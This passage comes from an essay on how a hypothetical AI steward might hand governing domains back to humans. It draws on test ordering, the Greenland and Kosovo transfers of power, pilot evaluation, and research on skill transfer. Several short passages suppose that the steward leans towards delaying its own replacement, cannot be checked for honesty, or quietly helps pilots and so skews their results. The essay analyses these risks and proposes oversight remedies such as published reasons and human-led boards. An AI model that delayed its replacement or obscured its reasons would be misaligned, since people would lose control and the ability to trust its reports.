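A first: *c*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ)·*c*ᵦ

B first: *c*ᵦ + (1 − *p*ᵦ)·*c*ₐ

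Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first if *c*ₐ/*p*ₐ is smaller than *c*ᵦ/*p*ᵦ. With more than two tests, the planner runs them in order of cost divided by chance of failure, lowest first.

Suppose testing humans on parks costs 1 and they fail with probability 0.05, so the ratio of cost to failure probability is 20. Testing them on banking costs 8 and they fail with probability 0.6, so the ratio is 13.3. Banking should go first because its ratio is lower, even though its test costs eight times as much. The expected cost is 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 8.4 if banking goes first and 1 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.6 if parks goes first.

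Testing banking first saves little here, and it would save nothing if banking's chance of failure were 0.4. The saving grows with the number of minor domains. With ten domains like parks, testing banking last has an expected cost of about 12.8, against 11.2 for testing it first. A steward that spent decades returning minor domains could discover only at the end that humans couldn't run the most important one.

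Roberts and Weitzman also show that a project can be worth starting even if its expected benefit is negative. In their model, this can happen when the standard deviation of the benefit is more than about 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing. The sponsor pays for a few stages to see whether the prospects improve, and stops if they don't. By the same reasoning, a planner who thinks humans will probably fail at banking could still have good reason to test them on it, as long as stopping the test would do little harm.

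### Where the testing rule breaks down

The rule assumes that a failed test costs no more than a successful one. A failed test of central banking could be a financial crisis. If failure does extra damage *D*, the expected cost of the test rises by *p*·*D*, and its ratio becomes

*c*/*p* + *D*

Banking's ratio is therefore higher than the parks ratio of 20 once the damage exceeds about 6.7, which is less than the cost of running the test. A real banking crisis would presumably do far more damage than that, so the safety order is the better one in this example.

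But testing parks first does little to prevent a crisis. It prevents one only when humans fail at parks and the planner cancels the banking test, which happens one time in twenty. Otherwise they go on to banking with the same chance of failure as before, so starting with minor domains mostly postpones the danger unless the practice makes people better at banking. If practice cut their chance of failing at banking from 60 per cent to 50 per cent, the chance of passing both tests would rise from 38 per cent to 47.5 per cent, which would easily justify an extra 0.2 in testing costs.

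The rule also assumes that a full return is the only goal. People who can't run a central bank may still be glad to have their parks back. If parks are worth returning in any case, the planner will run both tests, which cost 9 in either order. Testing banking first then saves nothing and makes people wait longer for their parks.

The two orders conflict less if the steward can test a domain without returning it, because the planner could then test the riskiest domain first and still return the safest one first. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of wind-tunnel tests on small models, which remove a lot of uncertainty about a new aircraft at little cost. A human committee could similarly set interest rates on paper for a year while the steward's decisions took effect. If this cost 1 and had a 0.3 chance of exposing a failure, its ratio of cost to chance of failure would be 3.3, which would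 put it well ahead of parks in the testing order.

### Who sets the order

The steward probably knows more than anyone about how each domain works and how well humans would run it, but in setting the order it would be judging its own replacement. Even an aligned steward, with no selfish reason to exaggerate the risks of leaving, could lean towards delay, because everybody would see the failure if it returned a domain too early, but nobody would see what people could have done with the lost years if it returned one too late. The public also couldn't easily tell whether the steward was being honest when it said a domain wasn't ready.

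Administrative law offers a partial remedy. Caputo notes that courts can check whether an agency gave its true reasons and considered all the evidence, even when they can't judge whether it decided correctly. A steward could likewise publish its scores and reasons before each decision, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Caputo also suggests that humans might keep some decisions, such as where to set critical risk thresholds. Setting the minimum scores for returning a domain seems to be a decision of the same kind.

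The people who will receive the powers have a stronger claim than the steward to choose the order, since they will live with the results and know which decisions they care about. But they might take a prestigious domain before they can run it, or decline one that is dull or expensive. Greenland chooses which powers to take over, while in Kosovo outsiders set the tests for handing powers over. These are only analogies because the outgoing authorities were human and depended on other governments for money and support.

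### Greenland: the recipient chooses

Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. The *Act on Greenland Self-Government* (2009) lists 33 fields that Greenland may take over. Greenland alone chooses the date for five of them, including road traffic and the rest of health care. It must negotiate with Denmark before choosing a date for the other 28, which include the police, the courts and financial regulation. *Greenland*, an official guide from the Danish Prime Minister's Office, explains that these fields need more preparation. Greenland cannot take over defence, foreign policy, monetary policy, nationality, the constitution or the Supreme Court.

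Several of the Act's provisions deal with problems that would also arise in a handback. Fields that share an entry on the list normally have to move together, so Greenland can't take over the police without the prosecution service. If the two governments disagree about who is responsible for something, either can refer the question to a board with two members from each side and three Supreme Court judges. The judges decide if the other four can't agree. The Act also requires Denmark to sell Greenland advice on minerals once Greenland runs that field. It contains no procedure for Denmark to take a field back.

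Greenland had already taken over many areas under an earlier law, the Home Rule Act. *Fields of Responsibility assumed by the Greenland Home Rule Government*, from the Danish Prime Minister's Office, lists the dates. Greenland took over schools and taxes on the same day in 1980, land use in 1981, electricity in 1987 and the health service in 1992. Police and financial supervision remain Danish. This order matches the one from the equally weighted sum, but the match is only weak support because the scores were guesses. Greenland's early control of taxes may be more instructive, because Indian ministers had to run schools without any control over finance.

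The official list has about fifty entries for the three decades of home rule and only four since 2009. Greenland took over minerals and the offshore working environment in 2010, the setting of clock time in 2023, and rules about flags in January 2026. The last two were not among the 33 fields, and Greenland took them over by agreement with Denmark.

Money is probably the main reason for the slowdown. Mikaela Engell, a former Danish high commissioner in Greenland, explains in *It's the Economy, Stupid* (2025) that under home rule, Denmark added to its annual grant whatever it had been spending on a field that Greenland took over, but since 2009 Greenland has had to pay for new fields itself. Its negotiators accepted this because they expected income from minerals, but that income never came. In 2023 the grant was about 4.1 billion kroner, more than half of Greenland's public revenue. Engell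 thinks that leaving so many fields with Denmark has also deprived Greenland of political experience and the chance to develop its institutions.

The slowdown may also reflect which areas were left to take over. Greenland took over most of the services closest to daily life first, and a small society may struggle to staff courts and aviation authorities however much it spends. In a speech on *Forslag til forespørgselsdebat* (2026), the Greenlandic party Siumut said the country still needed buildings, equipment, legal skills and trained staff, among other things. It wants Denmark to help prepare these before a transfer, partly because Greenland had previously copied Danish methods uncritically and made life harder for its citizens. In its reply, *Svarnotat* (2026), the government, Naalakkersuisut, also wants Greenland to organise and finance new fields according to its own needs.

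A steward could avoid the funding problem by sending money with each domain, as Denmark did before 2009, but this would not make people independent. Engell reports that many in Greenland see increased Danish spending as a deeper form of dependence. She also describes how Denmark first refused to help pay for new airports at Nuuk and Ilulissat. After Greenland approached Chinese investors, Denmark offered a deal that ended their involvement. Denmark's control of security policy had shaped the outcome of a project that Greenland wanted for tourism.

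Greenland's next choice suggests that recipients won't always start with what is easy. In July 2026 its government began taking over criminal law, as Sermitsiaq's *Naalakkersuisut iværksætter proces med at hjemtage kriminalretten* (2026) reports. Under Greenland's criminal code, courts choose the measure most likely to prevent another offence, and there is no set range of sentences for each crime. An expert group will consider whether to introduce ranges, and the responsible minister wants the law to reflect Greenlandic customs and values. Criminal law has its own entry in the Act, so Greenland can take it without the police or the prisons, which presumably cost much more to run than laws cost to write.

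Criminal law would come late in an order based on stakes, since a bad code can put the wrong people in prison. A steward that put safety first might have kept it for decades, but Greenland's government chose criminal law because people care about who writes it.

### Kosovo: outsiders set the tests

From 1999 a United Nations mission, UNMIK, governed Kosovo and gradually passed powers to local institutions. Under a policy called "standards before status", Kosovo had to show progress on democracy, the rule of law, minority rights and other matters before talks could begin on whether it would become independent. The programme had 109 goals. According to UNMIK's *Standards make Kosovo a home for all*, the mission wrote most of the first plan for meeting them, in consultation with local institutions.

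An early critique, *Pitting Democratic Standards against Sovereign Rights*, argued that the policy in effect postponed the question of status and risked a backlash against the international presence. In March 2004, violence broke out against Serbs and other minorities. The Security Council continued to support the policy but urged local leaders to concentrate on two standards: the safe return and rights of minorities, and freedom of movement (Security Council Report, *S/PRST/2004/13*, 2004).

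The UN then asked Kai Eide, a Norwegian ambassador, to review what had gone wrong. His report, which Annan (2004) sent to the Security Council in *Letter dated 17 November 2004 from the Secretary-General*, concludes that the policy lacked credibility. Both Albanians and Serbs thought the standards were out of reach in the short term, so neither believed the outsiders were sincere. Eide adds that the policy was partly a way to manage the time until foreign governments were ready to discuss Kosovo's status.

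The examiners had also helped to produce the results they were grading. A US diplomat told the Institute for War & Peace Reporting (IWPR), in *Is Kosovo Up to Standard?*, that nobody expected Kosovo to pass, but that its leaders were not solely to blame because they shared responsibility for governing with UNMIK. Tests like these can reward appearances. An Albanian activist in Mitrovica told IWPR that the progress was superficial and meant to please foreigners.

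The tests were not necessarily a pretext, since Eide agreed with Kosovo's Serbs that they were victims of a campaign to reduce their presence to scattered villages, and a faster transfer could have left them more exposed. He still recommended transferring more powers without delay, along with training, a few achievable priorities and firmer sanctions for misuse. Even where the UN kept the final decision, he wanted local people in executive roles so they would gain experience before taking over. For example, he proposed that they gradually take operational control of the police while UNMIK kept overall authority.

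Much of the frustration in Kosovo came from its disputed sovereignty and the recent war between its communities, and an AI steward's handback might involve neither. Credibility would probably be a bigger problem with a steward. Kosovo's leaders could read the 109 goals and argue that they were unrealistic, but people might not understand a superintelligence's reasons well enough to know whether its tests were fair.

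### Dividing the choice

The International Crisis Group also wanted benchmarks for Kosovo, but thought they should affect when an agreed status took effect, without delaying the decision about what that status would be. A handback could work the same way. Humans and the steward would agree at the outset which domains the steward will hand back and set a latest date for each. A failed test could delay a return until that date, but could not cancel it.

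Within the agreed list, recipients could choose the order. The steward would publish any objection with its reasons, and a board like Greenland's would settle disputes, with human judges casting the deciding votes. Each domain would come with enough money to run it, under a formula the steward could not change alone. The steward would still supply much of the evidence, but it would have to persuade people to wait. In Kosovo, by contrast, the people who wanted power had to prove they were ready.

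A fixed date could force people to take over banking or the police before they're ready. A human legislature should therefore be able to postpone a return by public vote, with each postponement expiring after a few years. Legislators might keep renewing the delay, especially if the steward governs well and taking over would be expensive. Greenland has left its police with Denmark for 17 years under an Act that lets it ask for them at any time. If voters left a service with the steward in the same way, the choice would be their own, but each year fewer of them would remember how to run it.

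## What a pilot in one domain shows about that domain

A legislature that has to decide whether to take a domain back or postpone its return again needs evidence about how well humans would run it. The obvious way to get some is a pilot, a limited return made partly to learn how well people govern. For example, ten towns might run their own schools for three years while the steward keeps everything else. If the schools did well, supporters of a full return would argue:

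1. Humans governed the pilot well.
2. The good result came from their own competence.
3. The same competence will hold at full scale, for longer and without help.

If the premises were true, it would follow that humans can run schools everywhere, though not that they can run any other domain. But each premise can be false even when the pilot's results look excellent.

The best evidence on this comes from trials of ordinary public programmes. The analogy is imperfect because those trials mostly test whether a programme works, while a handback pilot would test whether the people in charge are competent. The trials also took place without a superintelligence in the background.

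### Lucky results and missing failures

Small trials often succeed by luck, and people hear more about successes than failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared two groups of trials of "nudges", which are small changes such as a reminder letter or a simpler form. In trials from academic journals, the average nudge raised take-up of whatever it promoted by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two US government nudge units, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. The units had recorded every trial, including the failures. Selective publication in the journals, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 per cent of the gap, and differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. Most of the apparent loss of effect at scale therefore came from published trials that had overstated the effect.

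The earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), also asked people to guess the units' average result. The median guess was 4 points, but people who ran nudges for a living guessed 1.95. Practitioners may likewise be better judges of a handback pilot than people who have only read about successful ones.

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that humans are competent to run schools, and that a competent town passes its pilot 80 per cent of the time and an incompetent one 10 per cent. If one town runs a pilot and passes, the chance of competence rises to 92 per cent. But if ten equally able towns run pilots and the public learns only that at least one passed, the chance rises to 70 per cent.

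### Help from the steward

A steward can improve a pilot's results by supplying information or money, or by stepping in when something goes wrong, for example to limit the damage from a flood that a council failed to plan for. It might do this quietly and with good intentions, since an aligned steward cares about the people affected, such as the children in a pilot school.

AI help can reverse which group looks more capable. In the first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, the people with an AI assistant did better than the others, then did worse once it was removed. An evaluator who saw only the assisted problems would have picked the wrong group. The people who had lost the assistant also gave up more often, skipping 20 per cent of the problems, against 11 per cent for the others. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was smaller and not statistically significant.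 The sessions covered arithmetic and lasted about 15 minutes, so they can't show how large the effect would be for a school board.

In the example above, suppose the steward's help raises a competent town's chance of passing to 95 per cent and an incompetent town's to 80 per cent. A pass then raises the chance that the town is competent only from 60 to 64 per cent, so people learn almost nothing from the pilot even though it went better.

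The officials being tested can distort a pilot's result too. The working paper *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) covers 633 experiments since 1980 in which the Chinese government tried a policy in a few places before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. Local governments spent almost 5 per cent more on the policy area during a trial, and this extra spending disappeared when the policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for such distortions, and was more likely to adopt a policy if the trial sites happened to receive unexpected income from land, which had nothing to do with the policy's merits. Mayors hoping for promotion had a reason to spend more during a trial, and human officials hoping to keep a returned domain would have a similar reason.

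### Supporting conditions

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright explains why even a sound result may not carry over to other places. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, distinguishes "it works somewhere", which a good trial can establish, from "it will work for us". She writes the outcome *Y* of a policy *X* as

*Y* = *a* + *b*·*X* + *W*

Here *a* and *W* stand for influences that act independently of the policy, and *b* is how much the policy contributes. The value of *b* varies with what Cartwright calls the support team, the other factors a policy needs to work. A trial measures the average of *b* for the mix of conditions at its own sites.

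Suppose the decisions of a health agency run by humans add 10 points to a health index where the steward supplies disease forecasts and 2 points where it doesn't. If nine tenths of the pilot areas have the forecasts, the average gain is 9.2 points. If only a fifth of the country has them after the steward hands health policy back to humans nationwide, the average gain is 3.6 points, even though the officials are just as able.

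Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined extra food with advice for mothers. Malnutrition fell significantly, and the World Bank paid for a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years, malnutrition there was as common in the project's areas as elsewhere. Some families fed the child the project's food and gave the child's usual share to someone else. Men did the shopping, and in many households a mother-in-law controlled the food, so the project had given its advice to people who couldn't act on it.

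Missing support can also make capable people look incompetent, as it probably did with the Indian ministers who ran schools without controlling money or staff. A failed pilot is therefore a reason to look for missing support before concluding that humans can't do the job.

### Easy places and able people

Organisers of a pilot usually begin where success is likely. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured how much this matters, using a US programme that posted households energy-saving tips and a comparison with their neighbours' consumption. Utilities tested the programme in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. It cut electricity use by about 1.7 per cent at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26 per cent at the next 101. Allcott predicted the later savings from data on the early households, adjusting for differences such as house size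 and heating, but the predictions were still 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high.

Ten large trials in different parts of the country had not been enough, because the early sites were unusual. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas joined sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also started with heavy users, who had more to cut. An earlier experiment, on about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, had found effects three to six times as large as those at the first ten sites.

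A pilot can also mislead when the people running it are unusually skilled. Allcott describes two trials of an operation on the main artery in the neck. The trials accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. They found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. A handback pilot run by a country's ten best school administrators would have the same weakness.

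In China, more than 80 per cent of the experiments were in areas better off than average. Wang and Yang trace nearly half of this bias to political incentives, including ministers choosing places where they had personal ties. They also cite research that found little site bias in trials of microcredit and cash payments to poor families, so organisers can avoid this bias.

Allcott points out that starting with easy sites gets the most from a limited budget. In a handback, it would also limit the harm from early failures. But it is a mistake to treat the results from those sites as typical.

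### Being watched

People may also do better because they know someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect after studies at an American factory in the 1920s. The evidence is mixed. According to *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, a study from Tanzania, earlier research generally found that health workers followed better practice when observed, though other changes could explain some of the difference. *Healthcare Utilization Unchanged in the Control Arm of a Randomized Clinical Trial* found no such effect on how much care patients used. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) gathered 19 studies designed to measure the effect and concluded that researchers need new concepts to study it.

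For a handback, it matters most whether the scrutiny continues after the pilot. If journalists and auditors follow ten pilot towns closely and ignore the thousand that come later, the pilot will probably make humans look better at governing than they are. But good behaviour under scrutiny is part of how humans govern if every town permanently gets the same attention.

### Effects that need full scale

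A small trial can't reveal a problem that only a large programme creates. In 2010, Kenya's government began a pilot that hired teachers on short contracts outside the civil service. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018), Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. One group got money for a contract teacher under the charity World Vision, another got the same under the education ministry, and the last got no extra teacher. Pupils in the charity's group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those with no extra teacher. Pupils in the ministry's group scored 0.02 higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

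Those figures adjust for the schools' earlier test scores, which happened to be higher in the ministry's group. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The adjustment is reasonable, but the contrast between the charity and the ministry depends on it.

Four months after the pilot teachers started work, and long before any results, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union pay for them, and the government made them permanent within a year. Bold and colleagues think the dispute led teachers in the ministry's group to doubt that keeping their jobs depended on their performance. A union has little reason to fight over 64 teachers. Publishers, churches and unions might likewise ignore the syllabuses of ten towns but lobby hard once every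 town could choose its own.

Ordinary administration was also weaker under the ministry. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports that the ministry's teachers waited about three months for late pay, compared with two for the charity's teachers, and were in class 63 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent. Yet the ministry could succeed with the right design. Scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations where it combined central hiring, higher pay and training for school committees, although only four schools had that combination. The national programme left out the training, and the trial version most like the national programme had the worst results.

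Similarly, a programme in Rwanda to prevent violence between partners greatly reduced reported violence in its original form, according to Scaling Community of Practice's *Scaling “What Works” Is Hard To Do*, but a simpler and cheaper version for wider use was followed by a large increase. Such disappointments seem common. The World Bank describes a meta-analysis of more than 600 papers in which larger studies found smaller effects, and government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. But *How to scale up child development programmes* reports that a mentoring scheme still raised enrolment in seventh grade by 5.4 percentage points after the government took it over.

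### A better pilot

The steward should log all the help it gives, and human auditors should keep their own record of what officials receive. The steward would then withdraw the help in steps, with a lottery deciding which towns lose each kind first, so that the others serve as a comparison. Suppose towns score 90 with full help, 88 without extra money and 71 once the steward's forecasts stop as well. Losing the forecasts would then account for 17 of the 19 points lost. Evaluators should keep measuring after each step, because scores may recover as officials gain practice.

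*From Pilot to Scale*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, describes a study with a similar aim. The study will test whether a health ministry can reproduce a programme's results through its own training system or needs more intensive support in clinics.

Rescue is harder to withdraw, because nobody should let people drown to improve an experiment. So the steward could still step in, but evaluators would count the rescue as a failure of the town's planning, even if little damage followed.

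Drawing the sites by lot prevents anyone from choosing the easiest ones, as long as the towns' ordinary officials run them. Drawing lots works less well in a very small pilot. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, model a trial that leads to a larger one only if its result is statistically significant. With a large budget, a representative sample is best. With a very small one, it is better to study a single kind of site, because this gives the clearest signal relative to the noise. The best kind depends on how large an effect the designer expects there, how well results there predict results elsewhere, and how much it costs to study. A planner with three towns might therefore choose three similar ones, then draw dozens by lot for the next round. That second round is needed to catch false successes.

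*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes that funders state in advance what might make a trial unrepresentative and choose sites to guard against it. For example, planners who expect poor towns to struggle most could include enough of them in the pilot.

A human legislature should also fix the pass mark before the pilot starts, so that officials can't lower it after a poor year and the steward can't raise it after a good one. The mark should be a level of service that people would accept, because humans who had to match a superintelligence would probably never pass. The legislature should publish every result, because failures can otherwise go unnoticed. In China, according to Wang and Yang, an unsuccessful experiment usually stops expanding, and the government seldom cancels it openly.

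Finally, the pilot has to run long enough for the domain's slow effects to appear. A few years may be enough for park maintenance, but a syllabus needs at least as long as a child spends at school. If every other town waited that long, its officials would lose whatever skill they still had. The legislature could instead return the domain to more towns after good early results, with a right of re-entry, while evaluators kept following the original towns. Those towns would stay several years ahead, so their problems would give the rest some warning.

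## Whether competence in one domain predicts competence in another

Suppose a schools pilot goes so well that nobody doubts humans can run schools. Someone who wants to return banking next still has to add three premises:

1. Running schools and running banks draw on a shared competence.
2. The schools pilot exercised that competence.
3. Nothing decisive in banking was missing from the pilot.

The second premise can fail even if the first is true. Staying calm in an emergency probably helps in both domains, but a school board may go three years without one. The third premise is the hardest to establish, because a single missing element can make the argument fail. For example, depositors can start a run on a bank in an afternoon, and if humans can't handle runs, it matters much less that they are good at everything else a central bank does.

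The argument could also mean either that success in running schools reveals an ability humans already have and would use in banking too, or that running schools builds that ability. Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for the other. For example, a good chess player may also be good at mathematics even if chess lessons don't improve anyone's mathematics.

### When a result carries over

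In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim ask when researchers can apply an experiment's result to a population in which they haven't run the experiment. They call this "transportability". They complain that the standard literature mostly lists what could go wrong and rarely states the assumptions that would justify applying the result.

In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the answer is

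Effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

A planner could do something similar with types of decision instead of ages. Suppose officials in a schools pilot get 90 per cent of routine decisions right and 50 per cent of urgent ones, and only 2 per cent of their decisions are urgent. Their overall score is 89 per cent. If a fifth of banking decisions are urgent, the predicted score for banking is 82 per cent. But this assumes that officials would handle urgent banking decisions as well as urgent school ones, which is what the planner needs to find out. In a pilot with 200 decisions, the figure for urgent ones would also be based on only four cases.

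The second example shows why good data may not be enough. Researchers don't know people's ages, but they know their language skills, which vary with age and have no influence on the treatment, and find that these differ between the two cities. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers simply learn the language younger, but the researchers may have to adjust it if New Yorkers are older. The language data look the same in both cases, so the researchers need to know what caused the difference. Similarly, a school board might receive few complaints because it has able administrators, who might also be useful at a central bank, or because parents are loyal to their local school, which wouldn't help the bank.

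Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes at work in both settings and mark each one that might differ. Leaving a cause unmarked means assuming it works the same way in both, and if every cause is marked, nothing learned in one setting can be applied to the other. A planner comparing schools and banking might leave the national audit office unmarked if the same auditors check both, but would have to mark the technical knowledge officials need, the speed of events and the pressure from lobbyists.

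Pearl and Bareinboim's work is only an analogy here, because they study the same treatment and outcome in two populations. Between schools and banking, the task and the measure of success also change, so inferring competence in one from competence in the other is harder to justify.

A measure can also stop working once people rely on it. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a trial that finds cholesterol to be a good predictor of heart disease. Drug makers then rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, and researchers have to reassess how well those drugs prevent heart disease. If a legislature announced that clean school audits would let officials regain control of the central bank, officials would have a reason to make the audits look better than they should.

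*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines delegation in the opposite direction, from humans to AI. It finds that delegating one kind of decision to an agent with somewhat different values can be rational, but that delegating every kind requires near-perfect agreement. By the same logic, an AI steward would need much less agreement with humans to trust them with schools than to trust them with every domain.

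One of their examples also shows that a person's record depends on the problems they face. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, values and rule for deciding whether to open boxes with uncertain payoffs. Alice can reach three boxes, and Bob can reach those three plus two more that never lose money. Bob's gains exceed his losses by 1.57 per box, compared with 0.11 for Alice, although neither is the better decision-maker. Humans could likewise build a good record in schools because the problems there are easier.

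### What a pass is worth

A simple calculation shows how little a pass might reveal. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that humans can run banking. If they can, they will pass a schools pilot with probability 0.9. If they can't, they will still pass with probability 0.75, because most of what makes banking hard doesn't arise in schools. After a pass, the chance that they can run banking is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.55

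After a failure, it is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.29

A pass therefore raises the estimated probability that humans can run banking by about 5 percentage points, and a failure lowers it by about 21. Passes are common either way, so a pass is only 1.2 times as likely if humans can run banking as if they can't. A failure is 2.5 times as likely if they can't.

The asymmetry comes from how easy the pilot is. Suppose the pilot were much harder, so that humans would pass with probability 0.4 if they can run banking and 0.1 if they can't. A pass would then raise the estimate to 0.8, and a failure would lower it only to 0.4. Planners who want a pass to raise the estimate much need a pilot that humans could well fail.

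Repeating the schools pilot does not make up for its weakness as a test of banking ability, because every pilot tests whether humans can run schools. Treating each pilot as a separate test of banking ability would wrongly raise the estimate to 0.71 after five passes and 0.86 after ten.

Suppose humans who can run banking have a 90 per cent chance of also being able to run schools, and humans who can't run banking have a 60 per cent chance. Suppose also that humans who can run schools pass any one schools pilot 95 per cent of the time, and those who can't pass 45 per cent of the time. These figures give the same 0.9 and 0.75 chances of passing the first pilot. Ten passes would leave almost no doubt that humans can run schools, but would raise the estimate for banking only to 0.60, and further passes could not raise it above that.

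One success of a different kind could raise the estimate more. Suppose a human health agency handles a serious outbreak well, and that this is twice as likely if humans can run banking as if they can't, whatever happened in schools. The estimated probability that they can run banking would rise from 0.60 to 0.75.

These probabilities are invented, and the conclusion depends mostly on the gap between 0.9 and 0.75. If schools and banking shared more of the skills that decide success, the gap would be wider and a pass in one would be stronger evidence about the other. Research on doctors, mental training and young drivers gives some idea of how much people's abilities overlap between tasks.

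### How consistent doctors are

In the early 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced doctors and students diagnose standardised patients. Norman (2005) recounts in *Research in clinical reasoning* that they hoped to identify a general skill of clinical problem-solving. They found that students and experts used the same general method. Within minutes, both groups formed several possible diagnoses and then gathered information to test them. The experts stood out only because their first guesses were better.

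Success on one problem also poorly predicted success on the next, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If scores follow a normal distribution, a doctor who does better than average on one case has only a 53 to 60 per cent chance of doing so on another. Researchers concluded that diagnosis depended heavily on knowledge of the particular disease and turned from studying general reasoning to studying what experts know.

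Turnbull, Danoff and Norman (1996) found a similar inconsistency within a single day. Examiners in a 1992 medical examination agreed reasonably well about each performance, but the consistency between candidates' morning and afternoon results was only 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect.

These figures may understate how much ability carries over, because one case is a short and noisy test. If each case measures skill with a reliability of 0.4, for example, a true correlation of 0.5 between two skills will appear as 0.2. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analysed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. About 80 per cent of the measurement error came from differences between questions about the same case, so much of the inconsistency did not come from moving to a new patient. A brief pilot is therefore likely to be a poor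 guide even to later performance in the same domain.

Some habits seem more consistent across tasks than others. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* compares three cases that many students failed. Seven of 14 kinds of interviewing problem were more common in some cases than in others, but the frequency of problems with professionalism and physical examinations did not detectably differ. These were all weak performances, so the result may not hold for students in general.

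Correlations can also be much higher when two tasks use the same technique. In *E pluribus unum*, 27 non-experts outlined parts of the body on medical scans for radiotherapy. Their accuracy on a breast cancer case correlated at 0.63 to 0.67 with their accuracy on a head and neck case. Setting a school budget may use the same techniques as setting a hospital budget, but it probably doesn't use the same ones as deciding whether to rescue a bank.

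### Whether practice carries over

Even if ability in one domain predicts ability in another, practice in the first may not improve ability in the second. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which training helps with similar tasks, from far transfer, in which it helps with very different ones.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants. Its main analysis covers training in working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. People who had this training did better on other memory tasks by 0.30 standard deviations, or by 0.19 after the researchers corrected for unpublished failures and counted only studies whose control group also did something mentally demanding. On more distant tasks, such as reasoning and language, the gain was 0.12 before these adjustments and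 0.01 after them. The results were similar when the researchers added studies of chess, music, video games and exercise games, with an adjusted effect of zero on distant tasks.

Sala and colleagues acknowledge that some people excel in several fields. They attribute this to general mental ability, which helps people learn each field faster, rather than to skills transferring between fields. If the same is true of government, a country's success in running schools could be modest evidence that it has able people, but running schools would do little to teach anyone how to run a bank.

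Training programmes are only loosely comparable to years in public office. They are usually short, the studies tested people immediately afterwards, and none of the participants had to win an election or manage a ministry. But the results fit an old theory that skills transfer between tasks to the extent that the tasks share elements. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet found that gains on memory tests were proportional to the tests' similarity to the training. Future central bankers should therefore practise on tasks that resemble central banking.

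### Young drivers and staged responsibility

Graduated driver licensing is an everyday version of a staged handback. In the United States, people under 18 first drive under supervision, then alone but with limits on night driving, young passengers or both, and finally without restrictions. The idea is for novices to gain plenty of experience in low-risk conditions before they face riskier ones (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*, 2011).

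*Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) uses records from every state between 1986 and 2007. It compares places and periods with strong programmes, which restricted both night driving and passengers, to those with neither restriction.

| Age | Change in fatal crash rate with a strong programme | 95 per cent confidence interval |
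|---|---|---|
| 16 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16 to 19 combined | −3% | −8% to +3% |

The restrictions may have postponed some of the danger. Teenagers who had driven less on their own at 16 and 17 may have been less ready at 18, when the restrictions ended. If so, a handback that starts with easy domains might not prepare people well for harder ones.

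Another possible explanation for the increase at 18 is that some of those drivers hadn't gone through the graduated licensing programme. The rules generally apply only to those under 18, so a teenager can avoid them by waiting. The US road safety agency's *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (NHTSA, 2015) says that figures for 18- and 19-year-olds mix people who went through a programme with people who didn't. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* reports that in Ohio, people who got their first licence at 18 had higher crash rates over the next year than those who got one at 16 or 17. If this explains the increase, the danger lies in skipping the stages, and a steward would create the same danger by returning banking on a fixed date to people who hadn't prepared for it.

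A later meta-analysis, *Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), combined studies of crashes that caused injury or death. It found that crash rates under graduated licensing were 22 per cent lower at 16, 6 per cent lower at 17 and unchanged at 18. Only four studies covered 18-year-olds, and Zhu and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

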